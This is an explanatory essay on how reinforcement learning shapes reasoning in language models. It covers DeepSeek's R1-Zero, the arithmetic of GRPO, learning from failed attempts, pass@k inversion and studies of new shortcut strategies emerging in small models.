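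R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. It also scored 95.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. These results were outstanding in January 2025 but are now ordinary. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured 96.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen3.8, which has only 27 billion parameters.

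During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it went back over its work more often. While solving an equation with nested square roots, it squared both sides twice, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. The researchers took such passages as a sign that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop problem-solving strategies by itself.

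R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the researchers had people rewrite some of this reasoning in a conversational style, used a language model to produce thousands more examples like these, and fine-tuned the base model on them before reinforcement learning. They warn that R1's vivid way of reasoning mainly reflects these choices. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero. Because R1 was fine-tuned on examples of reasoning, R1-Zero is the better evidence on whether backtracking can develop without them.

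### How GRPO uses a failed attempt

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the value of each partial answer. GRPO instead compares a group of attempts at the same question. The DeepSeek researchers point out that the value of a partial answer is especially hard to estimate when a model backtracks, because the model may later correct its mistakes.

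Each attempt gets the weight

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. As before, the weight applies to every token in an attempt. (Two further terms limit how far the model can move at once.)

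| Correct attempts out of 8 | Weight of each correct attempt | Weight of each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

Rare successes and rare failures both get large weights. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the standard deviation of the rewards also determines how strongly training on a question moves the model away from wrong answers and towards right ones. This effect is strongest when half the attempts succeed and zero when they all succeed or all fail.

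The model therefore learns nothing from a question if all eight attempts fail. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports that, with 16 attempts per question, nearly 45% of groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% contained none at the end.

With other scoring rules, a model can learn from such groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) examines a fixed score of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, as the 2016 AlphaGo used for wins and losses. When every attempt fails, they are all penalised, and the paper proves that on average this raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. The effect is tiny if the model almost never succeeds, because very little of the probability taken from wrong answers then goes to right ones.

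GRPO can also reward a failed attempt, but only when training gives partial credit instead of scoring answers as simply right or wrong. If three failed attempts score −1 and a fourth scores −0.2, the average is −0.8, so the fourth gets a positive weight although it failed. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that this is common early in training and on hard tasks, where most attempts fail.

A third problem is that some of the growth in R1-Zero's answers that people took for deeper reflection may have come from the training formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO divides an attempt's weight by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, and the model can drift towards long wrong answers. When they removed this division and GRPO's division by the standard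 deviation of the rewards, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer, without a loss of accuracy.

### Training on failures alone

GRPO trains on successes and failures together, so its results don't show what the failures contribute. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* tests their effects separately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems with eight attempts at each, using only the correct attempts in one run and only the failed ones in another. The table gives the share of MATH test problems solved in at least one of k attempts.

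| Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Failed attempts only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% |

Training only on failures produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in first-attempt accuracy. It also preserved the model's range of answers, whereas a model trained only on successes solved fewer problems than before training when given 256 attempts at each.

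The reason is in how each kind of training moves probability. In the Countdown puzzle with 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, suppose a model gives 5 × 7 a probability of 0.6 as its first move, 7 × 3 a probability of 0.3 and 3 × 5 a probability of 0.1. The first is a dead end, and the other two can both lead to 24. A model turns internal scores, called logits, into these probabilities, and the paper derives how training changes the logits:

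- If the model tries 5 × 7 and fails, the logit of 5 × 7 falls by 0.24 units, that of 7 × 3 rises by 0.18 and that of 3 × 5 rises by 0.06.
- If it tries 7 × 3 and succeeds, the logit of 7 × 3 rises by 0.21, that of 5 × 7 falls by 0.18 and that of 3 × 5 falls by 0.03.

Rewarding a success thus lowers the logits of all the other moves, including the other good one, and if 7 × 3 keeps being rewarded, it eventually takes almost all the probability. Penalising a failure raises the logits of all the alternatives, in proportion to the probability the model already gave them. Penalties also have little effect on tokens the model was almost certain of, which protects the ordinary grammar and arithmetic in a wrong answer. The penalties for a mistake end once the model no longer makes it.

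The results for the second model, Qwen3-4B, are good evidence that this training draws on what a model already knows. The researchers switched off its reasoning mode during training and testing. Training on failures alone brought its score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets with the reasoning mode on, so the ability was already there. Training on successes alone didn't improve the score. Both models were strong at mathematics from the start, and a model with fewer good alternatives to its mistakes would gain less from having them penalised.

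*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. It also describes training a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions for the main model to learn from. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that models easily detect artificial errors but overlook their own, which tend to be plausible.

### What the base models could already do

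If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model already does, R1-Zero's backtracking should have been present in some form before that training. Liu and colleagues tested this by running its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions. The base model already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking", and sometimes set out to recheck a problem's conditions. R1-Zero did this more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

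The base model had probably learned the habit of backtracking from its training text. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek had not added such answers on purpose. R1-Zero had therefore very likely read examples of backtracking, even though DeepSeek had prepared none for it. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) also found occasional self-reflection in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, though far less than in a version fine-tuned on R1's output.

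Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested what happens when a model lacks the habit of backtracking. They trained two similarly sized base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown using PPO with four attempts per puzzle. Both scored poorly at first. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of puzzles and Llama about 30%.

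The researchers used another language model to look for four behaviours in the answers: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four, while Llama showed very little of any. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, with more checking and backtracking. Later, Qwen stopped commenting on its results (for example, that one was too high) and tried one combination after another until it found a solution. These later answers resemble the plain search records used to train Stream of Search.

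Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama a small amount of fine-tuning on Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The results depended on what the solutions contained:

- With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen had.
- With examples that showed the same behaviours but reached wrong answers, it improved just as much.
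- With empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length as the real examples, it stayed at about 30% to 35%.

The filler result rules out the explanation that Llama only needed to write longer responses. The results with wrong answers show that it didn't need correct solutions to copy, although it may still have learned something about Countdown from the incorrect ones. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two, so it did more than preserve what the examples had taught.

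A second experiment used no Countdown examples before reinforcement learning. The researchers searched a collection of mathematical web pages for the four behaviours and found them rare even there. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of text rich in these behaviours, and trained a comparison model on the same amount of mathematical text that contained almost none of them. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the first model matched Qwen, while the comparison model improved little.

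This is strong evidence that a base model's habits affect how much it gains from training on its own attempts. The researchers explain that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that appears in successful attempts, so it cannot amplify backtracking in a model that never backtracks. Their claim that such habits are necessary goes further than the evidence, which comes from small models, one puzzle and 250 training steps. Llama might have begun to backtrack with more attempts or longer training.

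### Large gains without the word "wait"

Kou and colleagues studied a narrower question on a much larger scale. They tracked the use of "wait", the best-known sign of a model reconsidering, during the training of many openly available models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning started from a base model that hardly ever used the word. Across these cases, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained almost absent in 17 of them. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it used the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other phrases for reconsidering, such as "hold on" and "let me check", did not replace it.

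OLMo-3 learned to write "wait" often from its training data, before reinforcement learning. Its developers released the model at every stage of training. It used the word about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its main pretraining, and about 4 times after a further stage that included written reasoning from other models. Reinforcement learning then raised this to about 12. This effect varies with the training method. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 examples to teach it to write "wait", then applied their own version of GRPO. The model stopped using the word, and its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

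Much of the large apparent gain from reinforcement learning may have come from the model learning to answer in the required format, rather than learning to reason. In tests by Kou and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 16.9% to 76.0%. Under different test conditions, Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same base model, before any reinforcement learning, by giving it the questions without a prompt template. With the template used for R1-Zero, the base model scored zero.

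These results show that a model can improve greatly on mathematics problems without using phrases like "wait", for which R1-Zero became famous. They don't show that the model never backtracks, since it can reconsider without using those phrases. Countdown may differ because solving it consists mostly of trying alternatives, while many problems in MATH-500 have a standard method that a model can follow from start to finish.

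The word "wait" does carry information when it appears. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an inserted arithmetic error, and let it continue. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" soon after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct passages. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become better at noticing errors and somewhat more likely to raise false alarms. However, models generally detect inserted errors like these more easily than their own.

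Measuring the behaviour instead of the word is difficult. In a sample of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, human experts judged that reinforcement learning had raised the share of revisions from 1.3% to 15.9%, but one language model's judgments showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. Gandhi and colleagues also used a language model to identify behaviours, but their main comparison was the number of Countdown puzzles solved, which a program can check exactly.

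### A proof about learning to turn back

Gandhi and colleagues changed what a model had learned before reinforcement learning. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) examines what reinforcement learning adds to imitation by proving a result about a simple maze.

A path leads from the start to a fork with W branches. Each branch has K stages and ends in a leaf, and one of the W leaves is the target. In each stage, L parallel links join the same two points. In every stage, a traveller coming back from a wrong leaf therefore reaches a point where L links lead forward again and only one leads back towards the fork.

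The first model trains only on shortest paths to the leaves. These paths never turn back, so the model learns to keep going forward but still chooses among the links at random on the way back from a dead end. With L = 4, it has one chance in five of taking the link towards the fork. If it takes any other link, it goes forward to the same dead end, as it was trained to do. To return to the fork, it has to get through all K stages without turning forward again, so the expected time to find the target is of order W × L^K.

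The second model trains by reinforcement learning on its own walks, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for every step. It learns to go straight to the end of a branch and, if the target isn't there, straight back to the fork. Its expected time is of order W × K.

Ignoring constant factors, these expressions give 3 × 4⁵ = 3,072 and 3 × 5 = 15 when W = 3, K = 5 and L = 4. The actual gap is larger. According to the equations in the proof, the first model takes an average of about 41,000 steps to get from one wrong leaf back to the fork, while the second takes 11.

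Learning to backtrack takes time because a model heading back along a branch may have come from a wrong leaf or may have turned round too early. At first, reinforcement learning can teach it to go forward again. As the model stops turning round by mistake, heading back becomes a reliable sign that it has come from a wrong leaf, and it learns to continue to the fork.

The step penalty is essential to this result. Any walk in the maze eventually reaches the target, so a reward for success alone would treat all walks the same. The penalty makes a walk that wanders around a wrong branch score lower than one that leaves it. R1-Zero had no such penalty, but its answers had a maximum length, and Wei and Kim expect such a limit to have a similar effect.

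Imitation also works if the examples include the returns. Wei and Kim prove that a fresh model trained to imitate the second model's walks also reaches the target in time of order W × K. The first model's weakness therefore comes from its perfect examples, which supports the case for keeping dead ends in training text. An outside program can partly make up for this weakness by stopping the first model from using the same link twice in the same direction, which reduces the time to order W × K × L, or 60 in the example.

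The model in the proof is far simpler than a language model. It is a table that gives the probability of each possible next link, based only on the last link used and the direction of travel, not on which leaf is the target. It has the map before training begins, and a dead end is obvious because the path stops. In Countdown or a mathematical argument, recognising a dead end is often the hard part. The table also gives turning back some probability from the start, so the proof doesn't explain how a model that never backtracks could discover backtracking.

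### Solved problems as training data

Training on another model's walks is a small version of an idea that the writer gwern set out in January 2025. He argued that much of the purpose of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor. Whenever o1 reaches a right answer after a long search, OpenAI can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. That model starts with better intuition, solves harder problems when it searches, and produces training data for the model after it.

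Gwern, thinking of AlphaGo's successors, expected a model's scores to rise quickly at first with longer searches and then level off, so a company would gain more by using the search to build a better model. The company might even keep its strongest models private for this purpose and sell smaller, cheaper ones trained on their output.

Removing the dead ends from a solution leaves a perfect path, and a model trained only on perfect paths doesn't learn to turn back, as in the maze. It was enough for AlphaGo Zero to learn the conclusions of its searches, because a separate program did the searching. A language model that searches in its own text would have to keep its ability to backtrack some other way, such as through further reinforcement learning after training on the cleaned-up solutions.

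Readers also asked gwern where the feedback would come from in fields other than programming and formal proof. One said that o1 had answered nearly every question in a university mathematics competition correctly, but with a wrong proof. Training on those solutions would teach the model the bad reasoning, as STaR did when it kept lucky guesses.

Gwern said he was trying to work out what people at OpenAI believed, and that he did not think the company was close to artificial general intelligence. He also wrote that, until models improved on tasks very different from those they had trained on, this kind of training might be a trick that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to its earlier pace.

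## Whether training adds new ability or makes existing ability more reliable, 2025 to 2026

DeepSeek's base model sometimes backtracked before any reinforcement learning, so it may already have been able to solve many of the problems R1-Zero later solved. A higher score after training can mean that the model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it used to get right only occasionally. Through 2025 and 2026, researchers argued about which was happening, and most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

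### What pass@k can show

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries and about a 92% chance in 256 tries. If the chance on each try is zero, more tries don't help.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems in one attempt. After training, it always solves six and never solves the other four. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems given many attempts.

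In practice, researchers make n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With four attempts and one success, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 1/2.

No number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. A model that fails all 256 tries could still have a success rate of about 1%, and even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. Pass@k can only measure what a model can do with a realistic number of tries.

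### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and questions about images, starting from models that already had some fine-tuning.

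The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

The gap can widen with more training. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

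| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 training steps, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a new problem on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems. This reversal is called pass@k inversion.

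The base models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and found that these answers resembled the ones the base model was already most likely to write.

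They conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently without teaching it new ones. But in their results, the base model doesn't always overtake the trained models when given many attempts. They compared six training algorithms on the same Omni-MATH problems, and with 256 attempts, three of the six trained models matched or slightly beat the base model on new problems. On MATH-500, all six were slightly ahead of it. These leads are small, but so are most of the base model's leads at that stage of training.

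Yue and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and kept finding better ones. A language model has too many possible texts to explore at random, so it relies on its earlier training to produce plausible answers. Answers very different from these are probably nonsense and fail, so training mostly reinforces answers the model was already likely to give. Imitating a stronger model avoids this limit. A Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given.

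### The objection about lucky guesses

A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such guesses explain why base models catch up. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning, with some checks by hand. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did better after reinforcement learning at every number of attempts up to 1,024. When Yue and colleagues tested the same trained model on the AIME and counted only the answers, its base model overtook it.

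Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers tends to encourage sound reasoning. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, so 26% of all answers are right. Under GRPO, an attempt with sound reasoning gets an average weight of +1.46, and one with flawed reasoning gets −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the verifier checks only the answer. The proof assumes that sound reasoning is more likely to give a right answer, and that the group of attempts is large and contains both successes and failures.

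Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. Among the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. On the AIME, after they removed questions that were easy to guess, five of six did, with one unclear case left out. These samples are small, but they show that the base model's rare successes weren't all luck.

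Programming problems give better evidence than mathematics problems, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found the same inversion in programming. But Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems with up to 1,024 attempts. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate the inversion in mathematics, but they don't explain all of it.

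### Why rare solutions disappear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the inversion to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 92.3% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct solution. Such groups provide no learning signal for GRPO, so training seldom reinforces the solution.

Zhou considers a case where training eventually settles on either the correct solution or a wrong one. For a problem with a 1% success rate, settling on a wrong solution lowers pass@1 by only one percentage point but lowers pass@256 by 92. Large gains on a few other problems can therefore raise the average pass@1 while the average pass@256 falls.

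Zhou argues that a model may lose its small chance of solving a problem, even if it learns nothing from that problem, because all problems share the same network. As training makes the model more certain on easier problems, it also makes it more certain on the harder one, and the rare solution may disappear before the model samples it often enough to reinforce it.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found evidence of this effect. During reinforcement learning, they compared how many training problems the model had solved at least once with how many the base model solved in the same number of attempts. The model in training was ahead at first but ended up behind. It also gave fewer different answers than the base model to problems it had not yet solved. Neither result should have occurred if training on one problem had no effect on others.

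Zhou proposes keeping the model close to its base version on problems that the base model fails in all eight attempts, while training normally on the rest. The experiments are less convincing than the argument because their figures are inconsistent. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only 201 overall.

Song and colleagues instead reward the model for rare final answers, with a bonus that shrinks as an answer becomes more common. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's exploration bonus, and it can work here because final answers repeat, unlike the thoughts Jang discussed. The base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average, even over many attempts, so a program can count them. The simplest version of the bonus helped the models solve more training problems but didn't consistently help on new ones. Versions that also penalised overused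 answers improved results on both training and new problems.

### Losing alternative routes in planning

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that training can also remove alternative solutions to problems the model already solves. The paper represents planning as finding a route through a network of points. In Blocksworld, each point is an arrangement of the blocks and each link is a legal move. The model, a very small transformer (the architecture used in language models), first learned from random routes through a network of 100 points.

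They then trained the model on its own routes, with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 for an invalid one. With this reward, each update is the same as imitating the model's latest successful routes. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is that the model keeps producing new routes to learn from. This training improved its accuracy on new pairs of points, while further training on the original routes reduced it.

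The model eventually solved every training pair, but it used fewer and fewer routes until it used only one per pair. Rewarding one good step takes probability away from the others, as in the Countdown example, and nothing restores the balance because all good steps earn the same reward. Wang and colleagues prove that variety is expected to keep falling even after the model reaches perfect accuracy. GRPO, by contrast, would stop changing the model at that point. As the routes disappeared, accuracy on new pairs also began to fall.

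Penalising the model for moving away from its starting version kept more routes but limited its accuracy. Q-learning, an older method from game-playing programs, did better. It trains the model to estimate the value of each step as the immediate reward plus the value of the best step that could follow. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for moving between unconnected points. All good next steps then approach the same value, so training doesn't push the model to drop any of them.

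However, Q-learning failed almost completely when it was rewarded only for complete valid routes. It needed a verifier that could check every move, which is easy to write for Blocksworld but often unavailable for reasoning in ordinary language.

### Longer training and outside help

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early. NVIDIA researchers trained a model for thousands of steps with ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning). They argue that the longer training lets the model solve some problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with many attempts.

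A related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes how such long training can work. The researchers started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned from R1's reasoning, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They used several methods to stop its answers from becoming too uniform:

- They sampled with more randomness than usual.
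- They skipped problems that the model always solved or always failed.
- They allowed unlikely tokens to gain probability faster.
- They penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, and replaced that copy with a newer version when progress stalled.

After about 16,000 GPU hours, first-attempt accuracy had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but they can't show whether the model learned to solve new problems. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k for a later version after more than 3,000 steps. If these later gains are confirmed, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured isn't inevitable.

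Longer training also stopped helping eventually. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's progress slowed after thousands of steps, and that performance then stalled or began to fall. BroRL tries to fix this by making more attempts at each problem. This might work because, by Zhou's calculation, a solution that appears in 1% of attempts is missing from 92.3% of groups of eight attempts but only 7.6% of groups of 256. Yue and colleagues had found that 32 attempts per problem preserved more solutions than eight, although the base model still overtook the trained one.

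Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined reinforcement learning with a little outside help. They repeated three stages three times:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to a few problems that the model rarely or never solves, and the researchers fine-tune the model on these.
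3. They choose a range of problems suited to the model's current ability and apply ordinary reinforcement learning.

They tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two years of the AIME and MATH-500. Their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the starting model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but they no longer solved 38 problems that they had solved before.

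Ordinary reinforcement learning had effects that varied widely around the average. It lowered Llama's pass@256 on MATH-500 by 18.2 points but raised Qwen3-8B's on the 2025 AIME by 24.4 points, slightly more than the curriculum did. Its effect thus depends heavily on the starting model.

Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the models, trained on R1's reasoning, solved only 78.2% of MATH-500 in 256 attempts, while R1-Zero had scored 95.9% on that test. The test conditions may have lowered some models' starting scores, in which case part of the gain came from recovering ability they already had.

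The curriculum isn't pure self-training either, since each round used 20 to 43 solutions from the teacher. These solutions amounted to very little text, but they covered exactly the problems where the model's own attempts were least informative. Cai and colleagues didn't test the teacher's solutions without the curriculum, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Guided-ReST had also used known solutions to help a Countdown model solve puzzles it otherwise always failed.

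### A task with known training data

It is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning gave an ordinary language model a new method or strengthened one already described in its training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew everything it had been trained on.

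The task uses 20 letters and a set of rules for replacing a letter with a longer string. For example, "a" can become "qs", "q" can become "nd", and "s" can become "iq". Each replacement string comes from only one letter, so the model can also apply the rules in reverse. To reduce "ndiq" to a single letter, it can replace "nd" with "q" to get "qiq", then "iq" with "s" to get "qs", and finally "qs" with "a".

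The model first learned from random chains of such replacements, some making the string longer and some shorter, with no goal. Each step used exactly one rule. The researchers then gave the model long strings and asked it to reduce each one to the letter it came from. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it had the right format and ended in the right letter, even if some steps broke the rules.

Answers could have at most 256 tokens. At level 1, a solution that applies one rule at a time fits within the limit. Such a solution is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on up to level 5. Training used only levels 1 to 3. The table shows how many of 16 problems at each level the model solved at least once before reinforcement learning.

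| Attempts per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the same problems and four attempts at each, rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but then levelled off. GRPO overtook it and kept improving until the end of training. Its lead was largest on the hardest problems. After GRPO training, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although the original model had failed each of those problems 1,024 times.

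The trained model did this by combining steps. The researchers checked every replacement against the rules and found two kinds of valid shortcut. One combines several consecutive steps into one, such as replacing "qiq" directly with "a". The other makes separate replacements at the same time, such as turning "ndiq" into "qs". Neither kind appeared in the original training data.

The model got better at applying single rules before these shortcuts appeared. Shortcuts that combine successive steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than single steps by about 12,500. Parallel shortcuts came later. The model reused the shortcuts it had found, so they became regular methods rather than isolated lucky steps.

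### Why imitation copied bad shortcuts

Rejection fine-tuning also led the model to try many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules. An answer could contain an invalid step and still end in the right letter, and the model then learned to imitate the whole answer, including the invalid step.

GRPO compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Suppose that n of the G attempts succeed. If a particular kind of step appears in s of the successes and f of the failures, the direction in which training pushes it depends on

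s/n − f/(G − n)

GRPO makes a step more or less likely according to the share of successes that contain it minus the share of failures that do. For example, suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. Its score is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the two successes, one of which contains the shortcut, so the model learns to copy it. A valid shortcut that appears in both successes and neither failure scores +1.

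The failures are therefore useful even though nobody labels the step that caused them. Earlier research on failed attempts had emphasised a different benefit, preserving variety. With unlimited samples, the two methods would initially push the model in the same direction, but rejection fine-tuning repeatedly copies small sets of answers, including their mistakes.

The model's training before reinforcement learning also mattered. The researchers varied how often the original training chains shortened the string several times in a row. When such sequences were rare, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. Adding more shortening steps didn't help if they were scattered among lengthening ones. The model needed examples of consecutive shortening steps, even though the training chains never showed those steps combined. Gandhi and colleagues similarly found that Llama improved much more on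 Countdown after it had been trained on text containing useful reasoning habits.

### The same test on Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by having Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, simplify Boolean circuits. These combine true-or-false values with operations such as AND, OR and XOR (which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). For instance, A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A because B XOR B is always false.

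Because Qwen had probably read about Boolean logic, the researchers replaced the names of the operations with unfamiliar symbols and taught the model their meanings through examples that removed one operation at a time. The model then solved 39 of 40 circuits for which a step-by-step answer fitted within the 128-token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels, with only 16 attempts per circuit. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut and contained no invalid steps.

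The model could apply shortcuts beyond the exact strings it had seen in training, but only to similar kinds of simplification. It used two shortcuts that had been necessary in training with new variable names on all 42 test circuits where they applied. It also simplified X OR (Y XOR Y) to X in seven of nine cases, though it had never needed that shortcut in training. But it never simplified (X AND Y) OR X to X in 11 opportunities. The first three shortcuts remove a part whose value is always the same, and the fourth does not.

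### Shorter plans without search

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make existing solutions more reliable. In the letter task, the researchers knew that the training data contained no combined steps, and the original model never solved the hardest levels in a realistic number of attempts. However, it had already learned all the individual rules and had some practice applying them in sequence, so the new ability built on existing skills.

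The results conflict less with those of Yue and colleagues than they may seem to. On Omni-MATH, the base model could already solve 69% of the new problems in 256 attempts, so training had many existing solutions to strengthen. Abdulsalam and colleagues chose problems where the familiar step-by-step method couldn't fit. They also trained for many thousands of iterations, while the longest Omni-MATH run had 450 steps. A training iteration for a small model on letter strings isn't equivalent to a training step for a large model on mathematics, but new methods could well take longer to appear than gains in reliability.

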